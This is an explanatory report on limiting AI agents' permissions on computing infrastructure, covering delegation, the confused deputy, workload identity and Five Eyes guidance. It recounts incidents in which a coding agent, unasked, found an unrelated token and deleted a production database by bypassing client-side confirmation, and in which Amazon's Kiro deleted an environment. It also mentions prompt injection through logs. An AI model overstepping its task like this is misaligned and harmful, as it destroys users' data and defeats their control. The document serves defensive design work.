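# Fine-grained permissions for AI agents on computing infrastructure

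## What an agent's permissions are and who checks them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are operations the agent can call, such as reading a log or restarting a service. Engineers now give agents work on computing infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases, storage and cloud accounts that a company's software runs on. An agent's permissions are the operations that those systems will carry out at its request. Permissions differ from instructions in the prompt, such as "Do not touch production", which the model usually follows. The system that receives a request enforces the permissions, so they hold even when the model does not follow its instructions.

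Take Dana, an engineer who administers staging, the copy of her company's systems on which engineers try out changes. She can also deploy new versions to production, the systems that customers use. She asks an operations agent to find out why the service "checkout" is failing in staging and to restart it. That job calls for two operations, and her own account covers a great many more:

| Operation | Dana herself | The agent, on this job |
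|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of checkout in staging | allowed | allowed |
| Restart checkout in staging | allowed | allowed |
| Read secrets (passwords, keys) in staging | allowed | forbidden |
| Delete the storage volume "orders-db" in staging | allowed | forbidden |
| Anything else in staging | allowed | forbidden |
| Touch production in any way | may deploy | forbidden |

An agent that simply used Dana's login could do everything in the middle column.

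### From Dana's sentence to a restarted service

The application that runs the agent sends Dana's sentence to the language model, along with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. Many applications fetch this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that agents use to discover and call tools on a server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks them based on the conversation, but the specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call.

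The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For Dana, the first is probably `read_logs`, with "checkout" as the service and "staging" as the environment. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that a model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code in the application (or, for a few tools such as web search, on Anthropic's servers) performs the operation and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and either requests another tool or finishes. Dana's agent may repeat this loop many times, reading the logs, restarting checkout and reading the logs again to check whether it started.

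When that code makes its call, the application attaches a credential to the outgoing request, so the model doesn't need access to it. A credential is a secret or signed object, such as a key or token, that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. MCP often involves two credentials: the application presents one to the MCP server, and the MCP server presents another to the system behind it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specification, every request is self-contained, so the server has to evaluate each call using the credential that arrives with it. The server may also tailor the tool list to the credential, in which case Dana's agent would never receive a `delete_volume` tool. Leaving a tool off the list makes a stray request for it less likely but doesn't block one, so a later check still has to refuse any that arrives.

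Suppose checkout runs on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts, restarts and supervises services across a cluster of machines. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server first identifies who is making each request, and rejects the request with status code 401 if it cannot. It then looks for a policy that allows that user to perform the requested action on the affected object. In the documentation's example, a user named Bob may read pods (running instances of a program) in one namespace, a named partition of the cluster. His requests to change those pods or to read pods in a different namespace fail. Dana's agent needs a policy of the same kind, with staging as the namespace.

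An administrator can install several authorization modules, and a request needs approval from only one. If every module denies the request, the caller gets a 403. Approved requests that would create, change or delete something then go through admission control, a further set of modules that can inspect the object's new contents. Any one of these modules can reject the request. Admission control does not cover plain reads, so a rule that stops the agent from reading secrets has to be in the authorization step.

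The authorization step receives little more than a username, an action and an object. It doesn't receive Dana's sentence or the model's reason for choosing a restart. The user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four distinct parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the difficulty of the subject to the separation between them. When Dana clicks a restart button on a web page, she both wants the restart and chooses it, and her browser sends her own login with the click. When she uses an agent, the model chooses the action, and a valid credential shows only that a program with access to that credential sent the request.

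Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as a proposal that another component must authorize. They accept that training reduces how often models propose actions they should not, but they object to relying on it because it works only with some probability and leaves no record of a decision that anyone could audit.

### Identity, permission and delegation

Most of the vocabulary for permissions and checks is older than agents, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set down much of it. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorize is to grant access. In the example, authentication establishes that a call comes from the account `ops-agent`, and authorization determines whether `ops-agent` may restart checkout. If `ops-agent` tries to delete orders-db, it should pass authentication but fail authorization.

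Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Dana is a principal, but her agent becomes one only if somebody gives it its own account. Otherwise the system treats them as a single principal, and its records show Dana restarting checkout at three in the morning whether she or the agent did it.

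A permission allows one kind of access, such as reading but not writing. Granting permissions one at a time is slow, so administrators group them into named sets called roles and assign those to principals. This is called role-based access control (RBAC). Dana has the staging administrator role, but her agent would do better with a role that contains only two operations.

A token is a small data object that one system issues and another accepts as a credential, typically with a signature so that the recipient can detect tampering. Many are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use without further proof, so a thief could use one copied from Dana's laptop. In OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access on a user's behalf, a token can carry scopes, which are text labels such as `services.restart`. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an OAuth extension for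 exchanging one token for another, leaves the meaning of each scope to the service concerned. Dana therefore has to look up whether `services.restart` means checkout in staging or every service the company has.

Least privilege means giving a principal only the permissions its work needs. It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. Surapani and colleagues argue that for agents it has to apply to the tools the model can see, the arguments it may pass, the data that comes back, and any authority it hands on to another agent. Dana's agent could have only two tools and still violate the principle if `restart_service` accepted any name and any environment, because the agent could then restart the production copy of checkout.

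*RFC 8693* distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a service that receives the agent's request cannot tell it from one of Dana's own. Under delegation, the request identifies both `ops-agent` and Dana, and shows that the agent is acting for Dana. This distinction does not determine how much the agent may do. *RFC 8693* allows an impersonation token to be narrow in scope or valid for only one use, while a careless issuer can give a delegation token all the permissions of Dana's account.

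### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on the program's identity. Most computer systems work this way. A command entered in Dana's terminal runs with her access, whether she or an agent enters it. The command "delete orders-db" includes no permission itself, so the system relies on Dana's.

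*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what can go wrong. It describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory, SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in the file (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

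Nothing had malfunctioned. Hardy finds fault with each obvious fix. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output in it. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler got its license.

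According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license, and no way to state which it was using for which file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose one of its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may access the object on the ticket. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file would have no ticket for it to give.

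Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance, an identifier that one tool call returns for later calls to use is "a name, not a capability", and a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it. This works as long as the server checks the right party. Suppose the MCP server in front of the staging cluster serves both Dana and the storage team, and holds a credential that can delete volumes because the storage team needs it. Dana's agent sends the server a delete request naming orders-db. If the server forwards the request under its own credential without checking what the agent may do, Kubernetes accepts it as authorized and the volume is lost, as the billing file was. The name might come from Dana, from a mistake by the model, or from text that an attacker has placed in a log or document for the agent to read, which security researchers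 call prompt injection.

### A plan that forms during the work

Companies have long given programs their own accounts. An engineer can set the permissions for a nightly backup script's account by reading the script, listing its operations and granting those. This is tedious but possible, even if the script branches on what it finds, because the code contains every branch.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that conventional software fixes its calls in code, whereas an agent composes its sequence of operations during the run, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read so far. If Dana's agent finds in the logs that checkout cannot reach its cache, it may read the cache's logs next. If it finds an expired password, it may read the secret that holds the new one. On another run of the same request, it may restart checkout and stop. All of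 these are reasonable ways to do what Dana asked, but permission for one need not cover the others.

Least privilege is awkward to apply to an agent because nobody knows beforehand exactly what its work needs. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

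Dana can limit the agent without predicting its plan. She cannot say what it will try, but she can say that no version of this job justifies deleting orders-db. She therefore doesn't need to give it permissions close to her own just to keep it from getting stuck. Zhou and Zhang want the initial grant to leave room for useful discovery while bounding the actions that can follow. They reserve the word "approval" for a person's explicit consent to a sensitive operation or to an expansion of the grant. The agent will occasionally be refused something it had good reason to ask for, such as the cache's logs. It can then go back to Dana, who may well approve the logs and still refuse the password.

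## What happens when an agent holds an all-or-nothing credential

An all-or-nothing credential allows every operation its owner can perform and can't be limited to some of them. If Dana's agent holds one, it can access the cache's logs, the password and orders-db, and if it tries to delete the volume, no server will refuse the request. Two incidents show how this can go wrong: a deletion at a small software company in April 2026 and an interruption at Amazon in December 2025. In both, the people involved gave different accounts of the cause.

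### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next.

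The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token, as it would have from any deployment script, and deleted the volume, which held the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

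Railway had precautions against accidental deletion, but none of them applied to this request. The dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, while the API erased them at once. Railway's command-line client asks for confirmation before it deletes a volume, and for a second login factor if the user has turned that on. As of June 2026, the client runs both checks on the user's machine, then sends the server a delete request that contains only the volume's identifier. A program that writes its own request, as the agent did with the command `curl`, skips both checks. Leaving `volumeDelete` off the agent's tool list would not have helped, because an agent that can run shell commands can send any request for which it can find a token.

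Crane had also put safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, the version control program, unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a confession. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, objects that a model asked to explain itself composes something plausible from whatever is in its context, including the rules. The objection seems right, so the reply is poor evidence of why the model deleted the volume. Crane's other conclusion, that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system, doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

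Eleven days earlier, a person had made a similar mistake with the same API call. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) described finding two volumes attached to one database and deleting one, which turned out to hold the production data. The call was dangerous for anyone who used it. But antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas the agent at PocketOS decided on its own to delete a volume and found a credential that let it.

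### Where Crane and Railway differ

Crane and Railway agree that the token could do far more than manage domains, but they disagree about whether he could have used a more limited one. Crane wrote that Railway didn't warn him how much the token could do and gave him no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning an unrestricted administrator. The following Tuesday, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account-wide access, the broadest level Railway offers, and that a suitable narrower level existed. He also conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave users more access than they needed.

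Each of them is partly right. Railway let customers limit a token to one environment, but Crane's job needed a token limited to one kind of operation, which Railway didn't offer. The scope is also easy to get wrong, because selecting "No workspace" when creating a token produces one that covers the whole account, according to Railway's *Public API* guide.

Crane wrote that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the original data, and he cited a line in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. He spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab said that the API call had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway held separate "disaster backups" at another site.

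Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

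The disaster backups worked, but Crane could not use them himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. When antjanlaban asked whether even a low-level snapshot survived, a Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described API deletion the same way. Customers deciding which credentials an agent could safely hold had to assume that a deletion call was final. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

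### Would a narrower token have stopped it?

Railway divides a customer's systems into workspaces, which contain projects, which contain environments such as staging and production. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access to the API, and they mostly follow those divisions:

| Credential | What it reaches | Choice of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | None |
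| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | None |
| Project token | One environment in one project | None |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects that the user selects | By level only: viewer, member or admin |

If PocketOS had used a project token, the outcome would have depended on the token's environment. According to Railway's documentation, a project token works only for requests to its own environment, so a staging token should have failed against a production volume.

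It is unclear whether a Railway project token can delete volumes only in its own environment. A volume can have a separate instance in each environment, and the client's delete request names the volume but not the environment. In September 2026 a user, 0xsikipon, reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can delete volumes but not rename them. The explanation given there is that a rename request includes no environment for the server to compare with the token's, but the delete request doesn't include one either. The server may look up the environment some other way before deleting. If it doesn't, a staging token might be able to delete a volume that production also uses. Only a test against Railway's server would settle the question.

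A staging token might not have suited Crane anyway, because he wanted to manage domains for his company's services, presumably including the production ones. If Railway accepts a project token for domain changes, one for production could also have deleted the production database. The writer at the Daily WTF created a project token to see what it offered, and also concluded that this was the narrowest kind available and could still delete volumes in its environment.

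Project tokens allow almost everything inside their environment, but not quite, as the renaming problem shows. Another user, replying to outbreakca in *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, reported that these tokens also fail on some changes to a service's settings. These exceptions have little to do with risk, since an administrator applying least privilege would be unlikely to let a token delete a volume but not rename it.

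If Dana's company had hosted checkout on Railway, a project token for staging would have kept her agent out of production, a large improvement over an account token. The agent could still have deleted orders-db, because orders-db is in staging.

OAuth tokens come closer to what Dana needs. When brezzy1337 asked on the forum why Railway was refusing requests to delete a service, an employee replied that the token appeared to come from OAuth and that deleting with an OAuth token requires the admin level. If the same check covers volumes, a member-level OAuth token could not have deleted PocketOS's database. The employee added that personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely". The OAuth levels are still too coarse for Dana to allow only a restart of checkout, because Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* equates each level with what a person in that role could do.

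A narrow token also restricts only the requests that use it. PocketOS's agent got into production with a credential it found in a file, not one it had been given for the task. An agent that holds a staging token but can read a file containing an account token has the account token's permissions. Limiting Dana's agent therefore requires both giving it a narrower token and removing any broader credentials it could find.

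Crane thought of his token as being for domains, but Railway's server had no record of that purpose and could not enforce it. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem inside Railway's own systems six months later. On 20 October an attacker partly escaped the isolation around a build, the process that turns customers' code into a running program, and read a credential from the host machine. Railway had intended that credential only for completing builds, but the internal system that scheduled build tasks accepted it as proof of a trusted client. The attacker used it to read stored records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets, then combined this with other exploits to decrypt variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway replaced the build credential the same day and invalidated every user session and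 token on 21 October.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

Unlike the PocketOS incident, which involved a token in a file, a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, involved a role. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), which summarizes the report, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, mainly affecting China.

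Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gives them the operator's permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but not in this case. A senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

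Amazon disputed the story in a public reply. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting, and that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

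These accounts differ mostly in which facts they call the cause. Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence but did not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper's sources say Kiro had the operator's permissions, which fits Amazon's statement that the engineer's role was too broad.

The two readings lead to different repairs. If the role was at fault, Amazon should cut it down to what the engineer's work needs. That would protect the system from the engineer, any script the engineer runs and Kiro, without a special rule for agents. If the fault was in letting an agent inherit a person's permissions, a role that is correct for the engineer may still be too broad for the agent. Dana, for example, can rightly delete orders-db because she administers staging, but her agent should not be able to.

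Amazon is right that a broad role is dangerous whoever uses it, but its comparison with other developer tools leaves out how often the unneeded permissions are used. An engineer or a script may go years without using most of what a role allows, but an agent may try any of it to finish its task. A role that is somewhat too broad can therefore be tolerable for years and become a serious problem once an agent has it.

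Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for production access. This restores the second person who, according to the newspaper's sources, was missing from the decision, but it doesn't by itself reduce the role's permissions. It is also unclear from the published accounts what happened to Kiro's default request for authorization. The engineer may have turned it off, or may have approved the deletion without seeing what it would do.

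### Why these credentials persist

Neither company meant to give an agent the power to delete production systems. Crane did not know what his token allowed, and Amazon said the engineer's role was broader than anyone expected. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described several habits that lead to unexpectedly broad access. The post draws on comments about the agency's February concept paper and on discussions with industry. It gives no figures, so it is evidence that practitioners recognize these habits, but it does not show how many companies have them.

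The simplest way to give an agent access is to hand it one's own login. NIST says individuals commonly do this with both personal and company accounts, but objects that it leaves gaps in accountability. A related practice is to run the agent on a developer's own machine under the developer's account. Many developers prefer to work locally, and this requires no setup.

Long-lived API keys persist for a similar reason, because they are often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Developers then leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where an agent like PocketOS's comes across one. NIST warns that agents may find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain privileges, even when the agents' own authorization is strictly limited. Roles, by contrast, become too broad because people accumulate permissions over the years and seldom lose any. Moving to a modern authorization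 system does not fix this if administrators copy the same broad roles into it.

People use broad credentials partly for convenience and partly because narrow ones can be hard to get working. About two years ago, in *API key with restricted scope?*, pascal asked Railway's forum for a token that covered a single environment. The project token he tried produced only "Not Authorized" errors, and the people answering him twice suggested an account token. He eventually worked out from Railway's own client that project tokens need a different request header, which the documentation didn't mention, and that they can't be used for certain queries. He then sent Railway a documentation fix. Most users would probably have taken the account token. Similarly, 0xsikipon found that renaming a volume from an automated pipeline required a workspace or account token.

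A team that adjusts credentials only when something breaks will tend to widen them. Permissions that are too narrow cause an error on the first day, which somebody has to fix before work can continue. Excess permissions cause no error until something uses them, so no ordinary event prompts the team to narrow them. Teams are more tempted to grant broad credentials when they use agents, because this avoids an interruption whenever the plan changes.

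Railway has since changed some of its defaults. Its remote MCP server gives an agent short-lived access to projects that the user selects, and no token is stored on disk. Railway also instructs automated clients to choose the narrowest token that does the job. In the same instructions, it tells AI agents working in a user's terminal to use the command-line client because it is "the shortest path". The credential is then the user's login session.

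## Choosing the identity the agent acts under

Dana's company could give an agent one of four identities. The agent could work through Dana's login session, share a service account (an account for programs, not people), have its own account, or act under a delegated identity, which names both the agent and Dana. The choice determines what information reaches a service with each request, and so what the service can check and record.

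| Identity | What the service sees | What the log records | How to withdraw access | Jobs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own login | Dana | Dana | End her session or revoke her token, which may interrupt her own work | Small jobs on her own machine, while she watches |
| A shared service account | `automation` | `automation`, whoever was behind the request | Replace the account's key, which stops every program that uses it | Fixed scripts with identical needs; hardly any agent's work |
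| The agent's own identity | `ops-agent` | `ops-agent` | Disable `ops-agent` | A nightly job, with no user present |
| A delegated identity | `ops-agent`, acting for Dana | Both | Cancel Dana's grant, or disable `ops-agent` for everyone | A request for help, such as Dana's |

### The four identities in practice

An agent that uses Dana's login is impersonating Dana. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents often work this way. Impersonation makes it hard to restrict the agent separately, because a cap on a developer's role limits both the developer and the agent that borrows it, as AWS notes in its advice to customers.

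AWS offers a partial remedy. The MCP servers it runs for customers mark every request they pass on to other AWS services. An administrator can therefore let Dana delete a file by hand but refuse the same deletion when it comes through one of those servers. AWS's sample log entry lists the developer's role as the caller and `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` as the service that relayed the call, but doesn't identify the agent. The mark is missing if the agent bypasses the MCP server and runs a command in a shell, much as PocketOS's agent did with `curl`.

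A shared service account hides the user as well. WorkOS's *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), from a company that sells login and authorization software, describes a payroll agent whose account can read every salary, so it may answer an employee's questions about a colleague's pay. The account also keeps working after the company demotes or dismisses the person who was using the agent. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of information security at the data company Immuta, says that a log naming only a service account doesn't show who authorized an action or why. Yet 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right, according to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

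A separate identity suits an agent that runs unattended, such as a nightly job. Microsoft calls this app-only access. According to its documentation, an application with the delegated permission `Files.Read.All` can read only the files that the signed-in user can open, while the app-only permission of the same name lets it read every file in the organization. Because no user's permissions limit app-only access, an administrator has to set its limits with more care. Snowflake's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026) recommends that every agent also have a named human owner who periodically confirms that its access is still appropriate.

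For a delegated identity, the system has to authenticate the agent and the user separately, and capture the user's intention to delegate. Google Cloud then records both identities in its audit logs. By default, Microsoft's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other kinds of account, so an agent's action appears to be an ordinary application's or user's until somebody looks up the account's identifier. When an administrator deletes a Microsoft agent identity, any user account that belonged to the agent stays in the directory. It can no longer sign in, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled.

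South notes that some agents alternate between working alone and working for a user. Suppose `ops-agent` checks staging every night under its own identity and helps Dana during the day under a delegated one. If the model can use either credential, it can try the other when one is refused. Ordinary application code should therefore select the identity based on how the job started.

### The intersection rule

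Once a service knows that `ops-agent` is acting for Dana, it still has to decide what to allow. Dana can't hand on authority that she lacks, so the action must be in the set U of things the user may do. The company decides how far to trust this program, whoever is using it, which gives a set A of things the agent may do. Least privilege adds a set T, the things the task calls for. The largest set of actions that stays within all three limits is their intersection:

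allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

A larger set would break one of the limits, and a smaller one would refuse something that all three permit.

Suppose several teams at Dana's company use the same operations agent. Its role lets it read logs, restart services and, because the storage team needs this, delete volumes, all in staging. For Dana's request, with "logs" and "restart" referring to checkout in staging, the sets are:

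- U = {read logs, restart, read secrets, delete orders-db, deploy to production}
- A = {read logs, restart, delete orders-db}
- T = {read logs, restart}

The intersection is {read logs, restart}, which is what she wanted. Here T lies inside the other two sets, so T alone would give the same answer. U and A start to matter when the user or the task changes:

| Set left out | Request | What passes | What should pass |
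|---|---|---|---|
| U | Sam, a contractor who may only read logs, asks for the same job | Read logs, restart | Read logs |
| A | Dana asks the agent to fetch checkout's new password and restart it | Read secrets, restart | Restart |
| T | Dana's original request | Read logs, restart, delete orders-db | Read logs, restart |

Without U, the agent is a confused deputy. Sam can't restart checkout himself, but he can ask the agent to do it. If he asked it to delete orders-db, the request would be allowed too, because the agent may delete volumes and the task, as he has stated it, calls for a deletion. In the demonstration system in Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026), one agent may open documents from every department, but a user named Bob, who has access to finance and administration, still can't get the personnel guidelines through it. The rule also limits Bob to documents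 the agent may open. He can open three of the five documents himself, but only two through an agent limited to finance and engineering.

Without A, any agent a user tries can use all of that user's permissions. Dana's company may have decided that no agent should read secrets, because a password in a model's context could end up in a log or a later request. With A, the agent stops at that step and Dana fetches the password herself.

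The usual practice is to leave out T. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines an ordinary application's effective permission as the overlap between what the user and the application may do, and Red Hat and WorkOS apply the same two-set rule to agents. This is nearly enough if an agent has one narrow job, because its role can exclude deletion. If an agent serves several teams, its role has to cover all their jobs, and only T keeps the storage team's permissions out of Dana's job. *Authorization for Agents*, from the open-source authorization project OpenFGA, describes a way to supply T, in which agents start with no permissions and receive narrow grants for each task. T is also the hardest set to write down, because at first the only statement of it is Dana's sentence.

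A nightly job runs without a user, so it has no user permissions to serve as U. It would fail in Red Hat's demonstration, which refuses any agent request that isn't made for a user. A company could instead drop U for these jobs and run them under a separate account, with a narrower role than the agent has by day. It could also use the permissions of the engineer who set up the job as U, but the job might then break when she changed teams.

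The sets can also change during a task. WorkOS recommends looking up the user's permissions at each tool call, so that an agent loses access to staging as soon as Dana does. Some services can't read a credential that names two parties or compare their permissions. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes putting a gateway in front of such a service to compute the intersection and issue a short-lived credential in a form that the service accepts. AWS can do part of the calculation itself. An application can attach a session policy when it takes on a role, and the resulting credential allows only what both the role and the policy allow. That covers A and T, but the application still has to account for Dana's permissions.

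### Should the agent simply mirror the user?

Some companies deliberately give an agent the same permissions as its user. Amazon did so with Kiro, according to the Financial Times's sources. WorkOS rejects this approach but acknowledges that it is attractive because the tokens already exist, nobody has to build anything, and the user's controls apply to the agent automatically.

Mirroring also handles Sam correctly, since an agent with his permissions couldn't restart anything. The company maintains one set of permissions for each person, with no separate set for each agent that can go out of date. An agent with fewer permissions than Dana will also sometimes stop at a step she could do herself, which may tempt her to give it her login.

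AWS replies that a developer's broad permissions rely on human judgment as a safeguard. Dana recognizes a production system and thinks before she deletes something, but an agent with her role can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgment. Scott wants companies to treat agents as "lower-trust identities" because their methods are hard to predict.

Neither includes measurements, and the argument from judgment will weaken as models get better at recognizing a dangerous step. Two other reasons to give the agent fewer permissions than Dana apply even if its judgment is as good as hers. Her permissions cover all her duties while the agent has one job, so withholding the ones it doesn't need does little harm. The agent is also exposed to prompt injection, so if it has all of Dana's permissions, anyone who can write a line in checkout's logs might be able to use them. Mirroring is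 easier to defend for an assistant that only searches documents Dana can open, because narrower permissions would hide results from her and the assistant can't delete anything.

### Proving identity without a stored secret

The agent needs its own identity before anyone can assign it a set A, and it needs a way to prove that identity. An API key in a configuration file would work, but another agent might find the key, as PocketOS's agent did. Workload identity removes the need for a stored key because the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) and related work the most mature option for authenticating agents.

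SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, software that implements the standard with a central server and a helper program on each machine. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) For `ops-agent`, the process would run as follows:

1. An administrator registers `ops-agent` with the server. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, the entry contains an identity, such as `spiffe://example.com/ops-agent`, one or more properties that a process must have to receive it, and a parent identity, typically that of the helper on the machine. The properties might be a Kubernetes namespace and service account.
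2. The helper proves which machine it is running on. On AWS, it obtains an identity document for the virtual machine and sends it to the server, which verifies it with AWS and issues the helper a certificate.
3. The server sends the helper the entries for programs that may run on that machine. The helper requests a certificate for each, and the server signs them.
4. `ops-agent` starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local connection, without presenting a password or key. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then gets the process's properties from the operating system and Kubernetes.
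5. If the properties match the entry, the helper gives `ops-agent` its certificate.

The agent can then open a mutual TLS connection, which is encrypted and requires both sides to prove their identity with certificates. A private key still exists, but it is useful only briefly. In the demonstration in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), certificates last an hour and renew automatically. If no platform can confirm a machine's identity, as may be true of Dana's laptop, an administrator can start the process with a join token that expires as soon as the helper uses it.

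The match is only as specific as the registered properties. If the entry requires only a namespace and a service account, every process in the agent's pod matches, including a script the agent has written. Google Cloud ties the identity to the place where it hosts the agent, so each agent gets a SPIFFE identity that administrators can name in access policies. It also binds the agent's access tokens to the agent's certificate, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

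A certificate identifies the program that is calling, but not the user it is acting for. Red Hat's system identifies the user in a separate signed token, and the receiving service verifies both the certificate and the token. The certificate doesn't grant permissions either, so a newly deployed agent called `summarizer-everything` has none until a policy lists some. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that SPIFFE authenticates "the container and not the content", so `ops-agent` still has a valid certificate if an instruction hidden in a log misleads it.

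### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates, which excludes both borrowed logins and shared accounts. Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released the advice jointly on 1 May 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026).

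The agencies want organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents and their authorized roles, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The comparison would expose an agent that an engineer started without telling anyone. Agents should use mutual TLS for calls to services and to each other. Their credentials should expire when the job is complete, and a high-impact action should require a credential issued just in time.

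A central policy service should check identity and authorization on every request. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a customer support agent gets broad access at start-up and then relies on stored approvals. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling component can use those approvals to reach account management functions that should have required a fresh check.

In another scenario, an agent that installs updates can write anywhere in the file system. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that. The intersection rule would block the deletion because it isn't in the insider's U. The agencies don't give this formula, but they criticize a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the user who asks. Their scenarios are invented, so the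 guidance reflects expert judgment and doesn't test how well the measures work.

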